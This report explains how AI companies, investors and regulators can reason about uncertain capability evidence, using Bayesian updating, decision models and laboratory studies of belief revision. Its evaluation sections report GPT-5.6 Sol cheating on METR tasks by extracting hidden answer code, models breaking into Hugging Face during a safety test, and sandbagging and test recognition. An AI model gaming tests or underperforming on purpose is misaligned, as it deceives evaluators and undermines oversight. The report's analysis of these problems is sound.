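# How AI companies, investors and regulators respond to uncertain evidence about frontier AI

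## What makes evidence about AI capability uncertain, and what a correct response would be

Frontier AI models, such as OpenAI's recent GPT-6 Astra, are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Their abilities emerge from training on very large amounts of data instead of being programmed one by one, so developers find out what a model can do afterwards, by testing it and watching it in use. The findings are often ambiguous. A model may fail a hacking test because it cannot hack or because the testers gave it poor tools, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to release the model, restrict it or invest in its maker. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that the technology is changing too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form.

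Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ways to respond to uncertain evidence. They can test again, add safeguards, limit access, delay a release or stop a training run. Investors can buy, hold, sell or decline to fund, usually based only on published results. Regulators can demand information, issue warnings, restrict a model or write rules, but they may see only what developers agree to show them. Independent testers have the same problem. Lawrence Chan, a former tester, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies grant testers access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side."

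AI companies, investors and regulators all respond to signals, meaning observations that bear on a model's capability or risk. The most common are benchmark scores, which record how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors closely studying a single chart of such results, made by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model has one particular harmful skill. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and records whether a model can break into them. Uplift trials compare people who do a task with the model's help to people who do it without, and the difference in their performance is the uplift.

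Staff self-reports are easy to collect but deserve little weight. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent estimated that AI tools increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but METR doubted the size of the gain. Informal polls inside Anthropic produced estimates of up to 12 times faster work, which METR considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Incidents are rarer and harder to dismiss. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Such an incident proves that a model can do something outside the laboratory, but not how often it would do it again.

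### Why one result supports several readings

Testers have to work to bring out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory bugs in a security benchmark. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several. Test results therefore set only a lower bound on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. The example is old, and Barnett and Thiergart acknowledged that later models might need less scaffolding, but elicitation is still difficult. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead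 of weeks.

A test also measures models less precisely once they can solve most of its tasks. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times human experts on each task, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The version of the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took humans eight hours or more. If a model solves many of those, there is little data left to determine the upper end of its curve. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration of the preceding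 months could be a statistical artefact. In a March analysis, METR (2026) also found that reasonable alternatives to its curve lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer tasks, which should help until models can solve most of those too.

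Cheating by models makes capability estimates more uncertain, most clearly in METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's standard practice is to mark cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, depending on how cheating is scored, the model was either roughly level with the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 or able to do jobs that would take a person nearly seven working weeks.

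No scoring rule fully corrects for cheating. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have completed the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR called none of the three resulting figures robust. Instead, it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

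A model that recognises a test can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and the result then understates its capability. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs that the model recognises tests than GPT-6 Astra showed. A model can recognise a test without sandbagging, but recognition weakens the assumption that it behaves in use as it did in the test.

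It is also uncertain how well test results predict real harm. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that the two models had broken into its hardest cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range had no security team to respond to an intrusion, and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also tested versions without the safeguards that apply to public users. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would still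 have to "obtain initial access" and evade or outpace the defenders.

Time horizons have a similar weakness. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work: a computer can score every task automatically, no other agents interfere, and few tasks punish a mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since a model that cannot do tidy tasks is unlikely to do messy ones, but the size of the gap between benchmark and real-world performance is unknown. METR (2026) notes that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Real-world capability can also exceed test results, because users may find methods that no tester tried.

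### How far a signal should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the standard for a correct revision. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability that a person gives a claim before taking a signal into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the signal, is how many times more probable the signal is if the claim is true than if it is false.

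Suppose a developer has set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has said in advance that stronger safeguards are needed. It thinks a new model is 10% likely to have crossed this threshold, and then a test flags the model. The test flags 80% of models that have crossed the threshold and 20% of those that have not, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have crossed, and the test would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 180 of the 900 that had not crossed. The probability that the flagged model has crossed is therefore 80 out of 260, or about 31%.

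Overreaction in belief means moving a probability further than the prior and the likelihood ratio justify, and underreaction means moving it less far. Someone who starts at 10% and says 60% after the flag has overreacted, treating a likelihood ratio of 4 as if it were 13.5. Someone who starts at 10% and says 15% has underreacted, treating it as about 1.6. An observer can't judge either response without knowing the prior, since someone who started at 27% would be right to say 60% after the same flag.

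The calculation also assumes that everyone knows how good the test is, which is rarely true with frontier models. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, including the reliability of a signal, is called ambiguity. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that the test works as described or that it flags half of all models regardless of what they can do. Averaging the two cases, the test flags 65% of models that have crossed the threshold and 35% of those that have not. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.9 and the posterior to 17%, so the person who said 15% now looks nearly right. In much of the disagreement over whether people overreact to AI news, the two sides agree on the result but differ on how far to trust the test.

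Weak elicitation makes a clean test result less reassuring. With the original test, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 20/80 and lowers the probability from 10% to about 3%. If poor testing catches only 40% of the models that have crossed the threshold, the ratio is 60/80 and the probability falls only to about 8%. METR's handling of GPT-5.6 Sol follows the same logic, because a measurement that could mean 11 hours or 270 should barely change a belief based on the other evidence.

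Multiplying the signals' likelihood ratios also requires the signals to be independent. A flag from a second test with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would raise the probability from 31% to 64%, but a second newspaper report of the first flag should leave it at 31%.

Bayes' rule also implies that the revisions a rational person expects to make to an estimate must average out to zero. Before the test in the example, the developer expects a flag with probability 26%, which would raise its estimate by about 21 percentage points, and a clean result with probability 74%, which would lower it by about 7. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel. If the developer expected its estimate to be higher on average after the test, it would already have reason to think the risk higher and should raise its estimate now.

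A long run of forecast revisions in one direction suggests that each was too small, so outsiders can use the pattern to catch errors. AISI revised its forecasts of AI hacking ability upwards throughout 2026 and progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. That looks like underreaction, but it is one institute in one year, and a single unexpected burst of progress could lead even a forecaster who responded correctly to revise upwards several times in a row.

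### Errors of belief and errors of action

The right action depends on the stakes and the burden of each available measure, as well as on probability. Decision-makers overreact in their actions when they take a more burdensome measure than the probabilities and stakes justify, and underreact when they take a weaker one than is justified. A measure that imposes little burden can be right against a grave harm even when that harm is unlikely, so a strong response does not prove that someone overestimated the probability.

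Suppose there is a 31% chance that the flagged model has crossed the threshold, and that the stakes justify restricting access for two weeks while the developer runs a better test, but not cancelling the model. A developer that estimates 31% and restricts access gets both the estimate and the response right. A second also estimates 31% but releases the model without restriction because it has probably not crossed the threshold. Its estimate is correct, but its response is too weak. A third estimates 60% and restricts access, which is the right response despite the wrong estimate. A fourth treats the flag as near-proof, estimates 95% and cancels the model, getting both wrong.

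After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, Help Net Security reports. He still told organisations to reassess their resilience. Reassessment costs little compared with a successful attack, so the advice can be sound even for an organisation that thinks an attack is unlikely.

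The outcome doesn't show who responded correctly, either. Of every 100 models that the test flags in the example, about 69 have not crossed the threshold, and a justified restriction on any of them will look like a false alarm. For the other 31, a developer that put the probability at 60% will look more far-sighted than one that correctly put it at 31%. Safeguards make outcomes even harder to interpret, because the absence of harm could mean that a safeguard worked or that it was never needed. And if testers never elicit the dangerous ability, it may never become known whether the model has it.

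A long enough series of cases would separate good judgement from luck. If a flagged model has a 31% chance of having crossed the threshold, about 6 of 20 flagged models should turn out to have crossed it. If the chance is 60%, about 12 should. But developers release few frontier models in a year, and the tests change from one model to the next. A single response is fairly judged by what the decision-maker knew at the time: the prior, the reliability of the signal, and the downsides of each available measure. Outsiders often lack the information to make that judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence when METR reported in November 2026 on the pace of AI development at the company. Readers could therefore see the conclusion but not how strong the signals behind it were.

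## When to act before the evidence is clear: decision models

Anyone who has to act on uncertain evidence can still compare what each choice would cost on average. In the simplest case, a developer either restricts a model or releases it. Restriction costs C, in lost revenue and lost benefits to users, whatever the model can do. Release costs nothing if the model is harmless, but causes a loss L if the model has crossed the capability threshold. If p is the probability that it has crossed, release costs p × L on average, so restriction is the better choice when

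p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

The action threshold is C / L, the probability of harm above which restriction is worth its cost. It falls as the possible harm (L) grows and rises as the cost of restriction (C) increases.

Before any test, the developer thought the model from the previous section was 10% likely to have crossed. Suppose restricting the model costs 1 unit, and releasing it if it has crossed causes a loss of 20 units, all of which restriction would prevent. The action threshold is then 1/20, or 5%. Release would cost 2 units on average and restriction costs 1, so the developer should restrict the model before running any test. This is not an overreaction, even though the restriction will turn out to have been unnecessary nine times out of ten.

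### What a test is worth

If the test from the previous section flags the model, the probability rises to 31% and the developer keeps the restriction. A clean result lowers it to 2.7%, which is below the action threshold, so the developer can release the model.

Out of 1,000 such models, the developer would restrict the 260 that the test flags, for a total loss of 260. It would release the other 740, including 20 that have crossed, which cause a loss of 20 each, or 400 in all. The average loss is 0.66 per model, compared with 1 if the developer restricts every model untested. The test is therefore worth 0.34. This is its value of information, the average amount a decision-maker gains by learning a result before choosing. Even a perfect test would be worth only 0.9, because the developer would still have to restrict the 10% of models that had crossed.

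A result has value for a decision only if it can change that decision. All of the gain therefore comes from clean results. A flag changes the developer's belief much more, but the developer would have restricted the model anyway.

A less reliable test can have no value at all. With the weak elicitation described earlier, a clean result leaves the probability at about 8%, and the developer should restrict whatever the result. At the same false-alarm rate, a clean result justifies release only if the test catches at least 62% of the models that have crossed. Doubt about whether the test works has a similar effect. If there is a 50% chance that the test flags models at random, as in the earlier example of ambiguity, a clean result lowers the probability only to 5.6%. Finding out whether the test works would be worth 0.17, so checking a test can be worthwhile even though the check reveals nothing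 about the model.

Restriction may also prevent only part of the loss, because users may get around the safeguards or a rival may release a similar model. The action threshold then rises to C divided by the part of L that restriction prevents.

| Share of the loss prevented | Action threshold | Best choice before the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | Restrict | 0.34 |
| 50% | 10% | Either | 0.54 |
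| 25% | 20% | Release | 0.14 |
| 10% | 50% | Release | 0 |

The test is most useful when the choice between going ahead with a model and restricting it is close. If restriction works so badly that the developer should go ahead even with a flagged model, the test has no value. Two developers with the same evidence and stakes can therefore be right to act differently if one has much better safeguards.

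The decision also depends on who bears the loss. A developer that would suffer only a tenth of the harm faces a loss of 2 instead of 20, so its action threshold is 50%. Even if it agreed with a regulator on every probability, the developer would release the flagged model, while the regulator, counting the whole loss, would restrict it.

The loss is the hardest number to estimate. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) compare frontier AI with medicine. When a new drug might damage the liver, doctors know what liver damage looks like and only need to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, nobody has yet seen or imagined many of the possible harms, so analysts have no complete list of harms to assign probabilities to.

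Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The underwriters' estimates would still be judgements, but rough ones can be enough. At a probability of 10%, any loss above 10 justifies restriction, so the developer in the example does not need to know whether the true loss is 20 or 200.

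### When a choice cannot be undone

The simple rule treats the decision as final, but an AI developer can often wait, learn more and then choose. Economists first worked out the value of waiting in studies of environmental policy. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and Claude Henry each considered land that a government could develop or preserve. A government that preserves a wilderness can still build on it after learning that it has little value, but it cannot restore a wilderness it has built on. Preservation therefore has extra value, even for someone with no aversion to risk, because it leaves the government free to use what it learns later. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

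Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is a commitment of this kind because a developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Suppose a model is 4% likely to have crossed the capability threshold, which is below the action threshold of 5%. Publishing it now has an expected loss of 0.8. Suppose too that a short delay would cause a loss of 0.1 and reveal for certain whether the model has crossed. Waiting would then have an expected loss of 0.14, which combines the 0.1 from the delay with a 4% chance of losing 1 from a restriction. The developer should therefore wait, although the simple rule would have allowed release. If it instead ran the model on its own servers and could withdraw it before much harm occurred, most of the advantage of waiting would disappear.

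Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the value of waiting, called option value, cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the example, the information is worth 0.76, so a delay that reduced the payoff by more than that would be a mistake. Hanemann also found that some of the standard conclusions change when a decision-maker can choose an intermediate level of development instead of all or nothing. AI developers often have such choices, such as releasing a model to a small group of customers.

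Caution can also be irreversible. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy or an investment may be unrecoverable, as when a company buys equipment that has only one use. Kolstad (1996) examined this problem for pollution that accumulates, where society may be unable to remove the pollution but may also be unable to recover what it spent on preventing it. In AI, a developer may never regain the customers it loses during a delay, and a legislature may find a bad law hard to repeal. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that governments that act too early may lock in poorly designed rules, while those that act too late may no longer be able to govern the technology effectively. They recommend that governments start building the capacity to regulate now, whether or not they expect to need it.

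Irreversibility therefore favours whichever choice keeps more options open, which will not always be the most restrictive one. A two-week pause is easy to end, so it needs less evidence than a permanent ban. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates the environmental idea to Dixit and Pindyck's work on business investment, where waiting also has value if a company cannot get its money back. An investor who declines to fund a data centre until demand is clearer may simply value the option to wait, and need not be pessimistic about AI.

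### When nobody trusts the probabilities

All of these calculations need a probability, and under ambiguity a decision-maker may be unwilling to settle on one. Suppose the evidence about a model is compatible with any probability from 1% to 8%. A developer that takes the midpoint, 4.5%, calculates an expected loss of 0.9 from release and releases the model. An ambiguity-averse developer judges each option by the least favourable probability in the range. At 8%, the expected loss from release is 1.6, so it restricts the model. Both developers interpret the same evidence in the same way and differ only in how much weight they give to the possibility that the worst estimate is correct.

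Maximin goes further and ignores probabilities. Someone who follows this rule chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Release could cause a loss of 20 and restriction causes a loss of 1, so they would choose restriction even if the chance of harm were one in a million. A clean test result would change that choice only if it ruled out the harm completely, which no current test can do.

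The conclusion also depends on which outcomes the decision-maker includes. If a restricted model might have helped defenders stop a cyberattack that causes a loss of 30, restriction has the worse worst case, so maximin favours release. Maximin is meant to avoid relying on unreliable probabilities, but it requires equally debatable judgements about which scenarios to take seriously.

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn this kind of caution into policy. Its common form holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version in 2006. Drawing on John Rawls, he argued that maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, is reasonable when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what it guarantees,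 and would risk unacceptable outcomes by choosing otherwise. He added that the threats must be realistic, so that policy is not based on disasters that are merely imaginable.

Frontier AI arguably meets some of these conditions. Estimates of catastrophic risk are unreliable, and some of the outcomes would be unacceptable. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because many people care a lot about the medical and economic benefits AI might bring. Someone can accept Gardiner's argument for a strict limit on AI if they think those benefits are modest, but not if they expect cures for major diseases.

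The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance. Regulation creates its own risks, so a principle that forbids risky action would forbid both regulation and inaction. He argues that people find the principle useful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. The objection is weaker against Gardiner's version, which applies only under specific conditions, and Sunstein himself accepts some precaution against catastrophe. He also argues that regulators must allow for uncertainty that no calculation can remove, a point Carpenter and colleagues cited in 2023. For AI policy, his objection implies that a regulator should examine the worst case of a restriction as carefully as the worst case of a release.

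### How fast society should adopt a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the simple rule to a whole economy that learns about a new technology over time. Every sector starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. They assume that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities, because a more capable system does more harm when misused.

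A sector should switch when

gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss if trapped

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The loss is the discounted value of everything a trapped sector would suffer. The model again compares a cost with a probability times a loss, but the probability now falls with time, because each year without a disaster is weak evidence that none is coming. In their numerical example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 uneventful years lower the probability to about 8%, and 40 years lower it to about 3%.

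The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage and speeding up as the danger declines. In the example, the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%.

If the technology grows at 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster growth can favor slower adoption. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, since the damage grows with the technology. It also places more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The result holds only if the damage is larger than the benefits. If the damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

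Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore some of the harm to others, and sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company, for instance, could profit from disinformation even if it were disastrous for democracy. A tax that differs by sector could correct both errors, but regulators would need to know the damage in every sector. A single tax on all sectors would slow adoption without changing its order. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer safety record. This can be better than no regulation but generally falls short of the best outcome.

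Nobody has measured the quantities behind the 40- and 60-year figures. For the initial probability of a disaster, Acemoglu and Lensman took the median AI expert's estimate of existential risk from a survey, about 10%, and doubled it to cover lesser disasters. They acknowledge a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the values. Their paper makes a good case that irreversible harm can justify slow adoption, but provides little evidence on how slow it should be.

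Acemoglu and Lensman's recommendation also depends on how society learns about harms. They assume that evidence arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using AI. If learning requires use, waiting produces no evidence, so there is less reason to wait.

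Gans divides time into two periods, and the effect is easy to calculate with the earlier numbers. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, does damage of 20 per period. The second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, society should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 5%. Now suppose that full adoption in the first period reveals any harm and that society can then stop. Adoption is worthwhile if

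1 − 20p + 0.9 × (1 − p) > 0

which is true for any probability up to about 9%. At 7%, society should accept an expected loss in the first period in order to find out whether it can use AI safely in the second.

The case for adopting quickly is weaker if adoption is irreversible. An optimist who would have adopted fully without learning should start on a smaller scale, to limit the damage if the technology proves harmful. A mild pessimist who would not have adopted at all may still want a small trial. When the evidence comes from the laboratory instead of from adoption, there is never a reason to adopt faster in order to learn. The prospect of laboratory evidence doesn't change the first decision if adoption is reversible, but it gives optimists a reason to wait if adoption is irreversible.

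How much can be learned about a harm without deploying AI probably depends on the harm. A developer can test hacking ability in a simulated network, but Gans doubts that laboratory tests can predict how AI will change students' motivation or the behaviour of social media users. His argument for faster adoption is therefore strongest for harms that emerge slowly from use and that society can still correct, and weak for attacks that would be catastrophic the first time they happened. Gans doesn't estimate how much can be learned about either kind of harm from real deployment.

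### Why developers and regulators may need a trial

Developers and regulators may also disagree about the risk from the start. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, by an amount regulators cannot observe. In their model, a developer can release an algorithm to everyone immediately or to a limited group in a beta test. A larger test is more likely to produce useful information but exposes more people to harm.

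If the law made developers pay for all the harm they cause, they would make the socially best choice as long as everyone held the same beliefs about the risk. But suppose a developer thinks serious harm is 2% likely and the regulator thinks it is 10% likely. If the harm would cause a loss of 20 and release would bring a benefit of 1, the developer expects to pay 0.4 and goes ahead, while the regulator expects harm of 2 and would prefer that it didn't. A tax on expected harm, charged in advance, could correct this only if it took the developer's beliefs into account. Since the tax would be lower for pessimists, developers would have a reason to pretend to be worried.

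Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release. If it is high, the regulator limits the developer to a test on a set number of users, then approves or withdraws the algorithm based on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because every developer in their model would want to release at least as widely as the limit allows. They see Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example of a company choosing such a test for itself.

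How well the policy works depends on how accurately the regulator estimates the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues define the best outcome by society's estimate of the risk, which the regulator shares. If that estimate is too high, the regulator will limit safe algorithms, and the result will still be optimal by the model's definition. No one has measured how much more optimistic AI developers are than society, or how many users a test would need to reveal a rare but serious harm.

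They also model irreversible release very simply, by giving the second period no weight, so a test has no value and the regulator must allow or forbid release at once. A real regulator could ask for laboratory tests first, an option that matters most when a developer wants to publish a model's weights.

Small changes in assumptions have produced different advice. An earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo, 2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. In a separate paper on the direction of innovation, Gans concludes that liability after the harm outperforms restrictions beforehand in many scenarios. Liability is most attractive when developers know more than regulators and can afford to pay for the damage. A catastrophe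 that would bankrupt the developer does not reliably meet either condition, so testing and approval suit it better.

### How late tests may detect a dangerous model

A regulator that relies on tests also needs to know how long they might miss a danger. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) measures danger on a single scale and assumes that it rises as models improve. Each test checks for a particular level of danger, and the testers' estimate is the highest level they detect. The paper also assumes that tests never detect a danger that isn't there, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

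The quality of the tests at each level is their sensitivity, k. If k is constant, the probability of failing to notice that a model has crossed a threshold is

e^(−k × D)

where D is how far past the threshold the model has gone. Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. In their example, a weak set of tests has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a strong set has a sensitivity of 2. The weak tests eventually underestimate the danger by about two levels on average and the strong ones by about half a level. If danger rises by one level per period, the weak tests detect the crossing about 1.5 periods late and the strong ones about 0.5 periods late. By the time models reach level 10, the weak tests still have an 8% chance of having missed the crossing.

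The results are much worse if testers have not prepared for more dangerous models. If sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, the weak tests have a 40% chance of missing the crossing altogether. The strong tests have only about a 10% chance, mostly because they are so sensitive between levels 5 and 6. If the threshold is in the poorly tested range, both sets can miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

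Assuming no false alarms, the developer in the earlier example could justify releasing the model after a clean result only if the tests caught at least 53% of models that had crossed the threshold. The weak tests reach that rate only for models about 1.5 levels past the threshold. They are least informative about models that have just crossed it, when an early warning would be most useful.

Bova and colleagues argue that competition makes the problem worse. Companies racing to release a model have less time for tests and less reason to pay for new ones. In the paper's simulation, early investment produces good tests for the next few levels of danger, then spending falls. The tests work until models outgrow them. The estimates then fall far behind the true danger, and the chance of detecting a threshold crossing drops sharply. A regulator could easily mistake the early success for proof that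 the danger is well understood. But Bova and colleagues assumed the fall in spending, so the simulation shows its effects and doesn't show whether competition causes it.

One recommendation is to divide a testing budget between dangers that current models are close to posing and more severe ones. Testers who look only for the nearby dangers may be unprepared for a sudden jump. If they test only for a distant threshold, they may see no warning as models approach it, and may even cut spending because nothing seems to be happening.

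Bova and colleagues exclude false alarms, so they can show how tests lead to underreaction but not overreaction. Real tests can err in both directions, as METR's difficulty in scoring GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A regulator that treated every alarm as correct could restrict many harmless AI models, and their decision model would not capture the resulting harm.

Nobody knows the sensitivity of real tests either. Bova and colleagues concluded that they could not yet derive it from the published results of evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users. That would take separate experiments to measure each test's accuracy. Without them, a developer may not know whether a clean result is strong enough evidence to justify release.

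## Laboratory experiments on how people weigh weak and strong evidence

People misjudge evidence even when they know exactly how reliable it is. Psychologists and economists have studied these mistakes in the laboratory since the 1960s. Experimenters set every probability, so they can compare the subjects' answers with the correct answer from Bayes' rule.

The classic task uses bags or urns of coloured balls. Subjects know, for instance, that one urn holds mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. The experimenter secretly picks an urn, draws some balls and asks how likely it is that they came from the mostly red one. The psychologist Ward Edwards found that people revise their beliefs too slowly in such tasks, and he called this conservatism. Other psychologists found that people make the opposite error and draw bold conclusions from tiny samples.

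Griffin and Tversky (2012), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, a paper first published in 1992, explained how both could be true. They distinguished how extreme evidence looks from how reliable it is, and argued that people give too much weight to the first and too little to the second. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, describe one of Griffin and Tversky's examples. A biased coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of a heads bias by 7/3 and each tail divides them by the same amount, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Four heads in 5 flips make a heads bias 93% likely, while 32 heads in 60 flips make it 97% likely. People find the 5 flips more convincing because 80% heads looks far more striking than 53%. They therefore overreact to small samples and underreact to large ones.

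### When the situation may be changing

Massey and Wu extended this idea to situations that can change without warning. In their experiments, a computer draws balls one at a time, at first from a bin of mostly red balls. Before each draw, it may switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue balls. Subjects see the balls but not the switch, and after each ball they estimate the probability that the switch has happened.

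The correct answer depends on the colours drawn, how different the two bins are, and how likely a switch is before each draw. The screen showed the last two throughout. Suppose the first ball is blue. If the bins hold 60% and 40% red balls and a switch is 2% likely, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the probability that a switch has happened should rise to 3%. If the bins hold 90% and 10% red balls and a switch is 20% likely, the likelihood ratio is 9 and the probability should rise to 69%.

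Massey and Wu recruited 40 people at the University of Chicago, who each judged 18 sequences of 10 balls. The 12 conditions combined three pairs of bins with four switch probabilities. Subjects could earn up to 10 cents for each estimate and lost money for confident mistakes. They made $11.62 on average, while someone who followed Bayes' rule would have made $14.23.

The subjects responded to the differences between conditions, but not enough. Massey and Wu estimated that subjects treated a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as about 2.1, and a ratio of 9 as about 5.5. They also estimated that subjects treated a 2% chance of a switch as about 3.4%, and a 20% chance as 10%. These estimates give the following results for a first blue ball.

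| Chance of a switch | Red balls in the two bins | Correct probability | Probability implied by subjects' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% and 40% | 3% | 7% |
| 2% | 90% and 10% | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 60% and 40% | 27% | 19% |
| 20% | 90% and 10% | 69% | 38% |

Massey and Wu call this error system neglect. People respond mainly to the blue ball they see and too little to the system that produced it. When the signals are noisy and the environment is stable, a blue ball should barely change their beliefs, because the red bin often produces blue balls and switches are rare. People still treat it as informative, so they overreact. When the signals are precise and the environment is unstable, a blue ball is strong evidence of a switch, but people treat it as only moderately informative, so they underreact.

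This first experiment is better evidence for the pattern than for overreaction itself. When Massey and Wu measured each revision from the subject's own previous estimate, they found underreaction in 11 of the 12 conditions. In the most unstable and precise condition, the typical revision after a blue ball was 12 percentage points when it should have been 23. In the most stable and noisy condition, it was 2 points instead of 6.

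Random mistakes could also have produced part of the pattern, since someone whose correct answer is close to 100% can only err downwards. Massey and Wu therefore gave 32 undergraduates sequences of six balls, chosen so that the correct answer was nearly the same in every condition. For example, the probability of a switch is 41% after three red balls followed by three blue ones if the bins are similar and switches are rare. It is about the same after a sequence with only two blue balls if the bins are more distinct and switches more frequent. The subjects still overreacted most in the noisy, stable conditions and underreacted most in the precise, unstable ones. For 29 of the 32, most comparisons between conditions went in the predicted direction.

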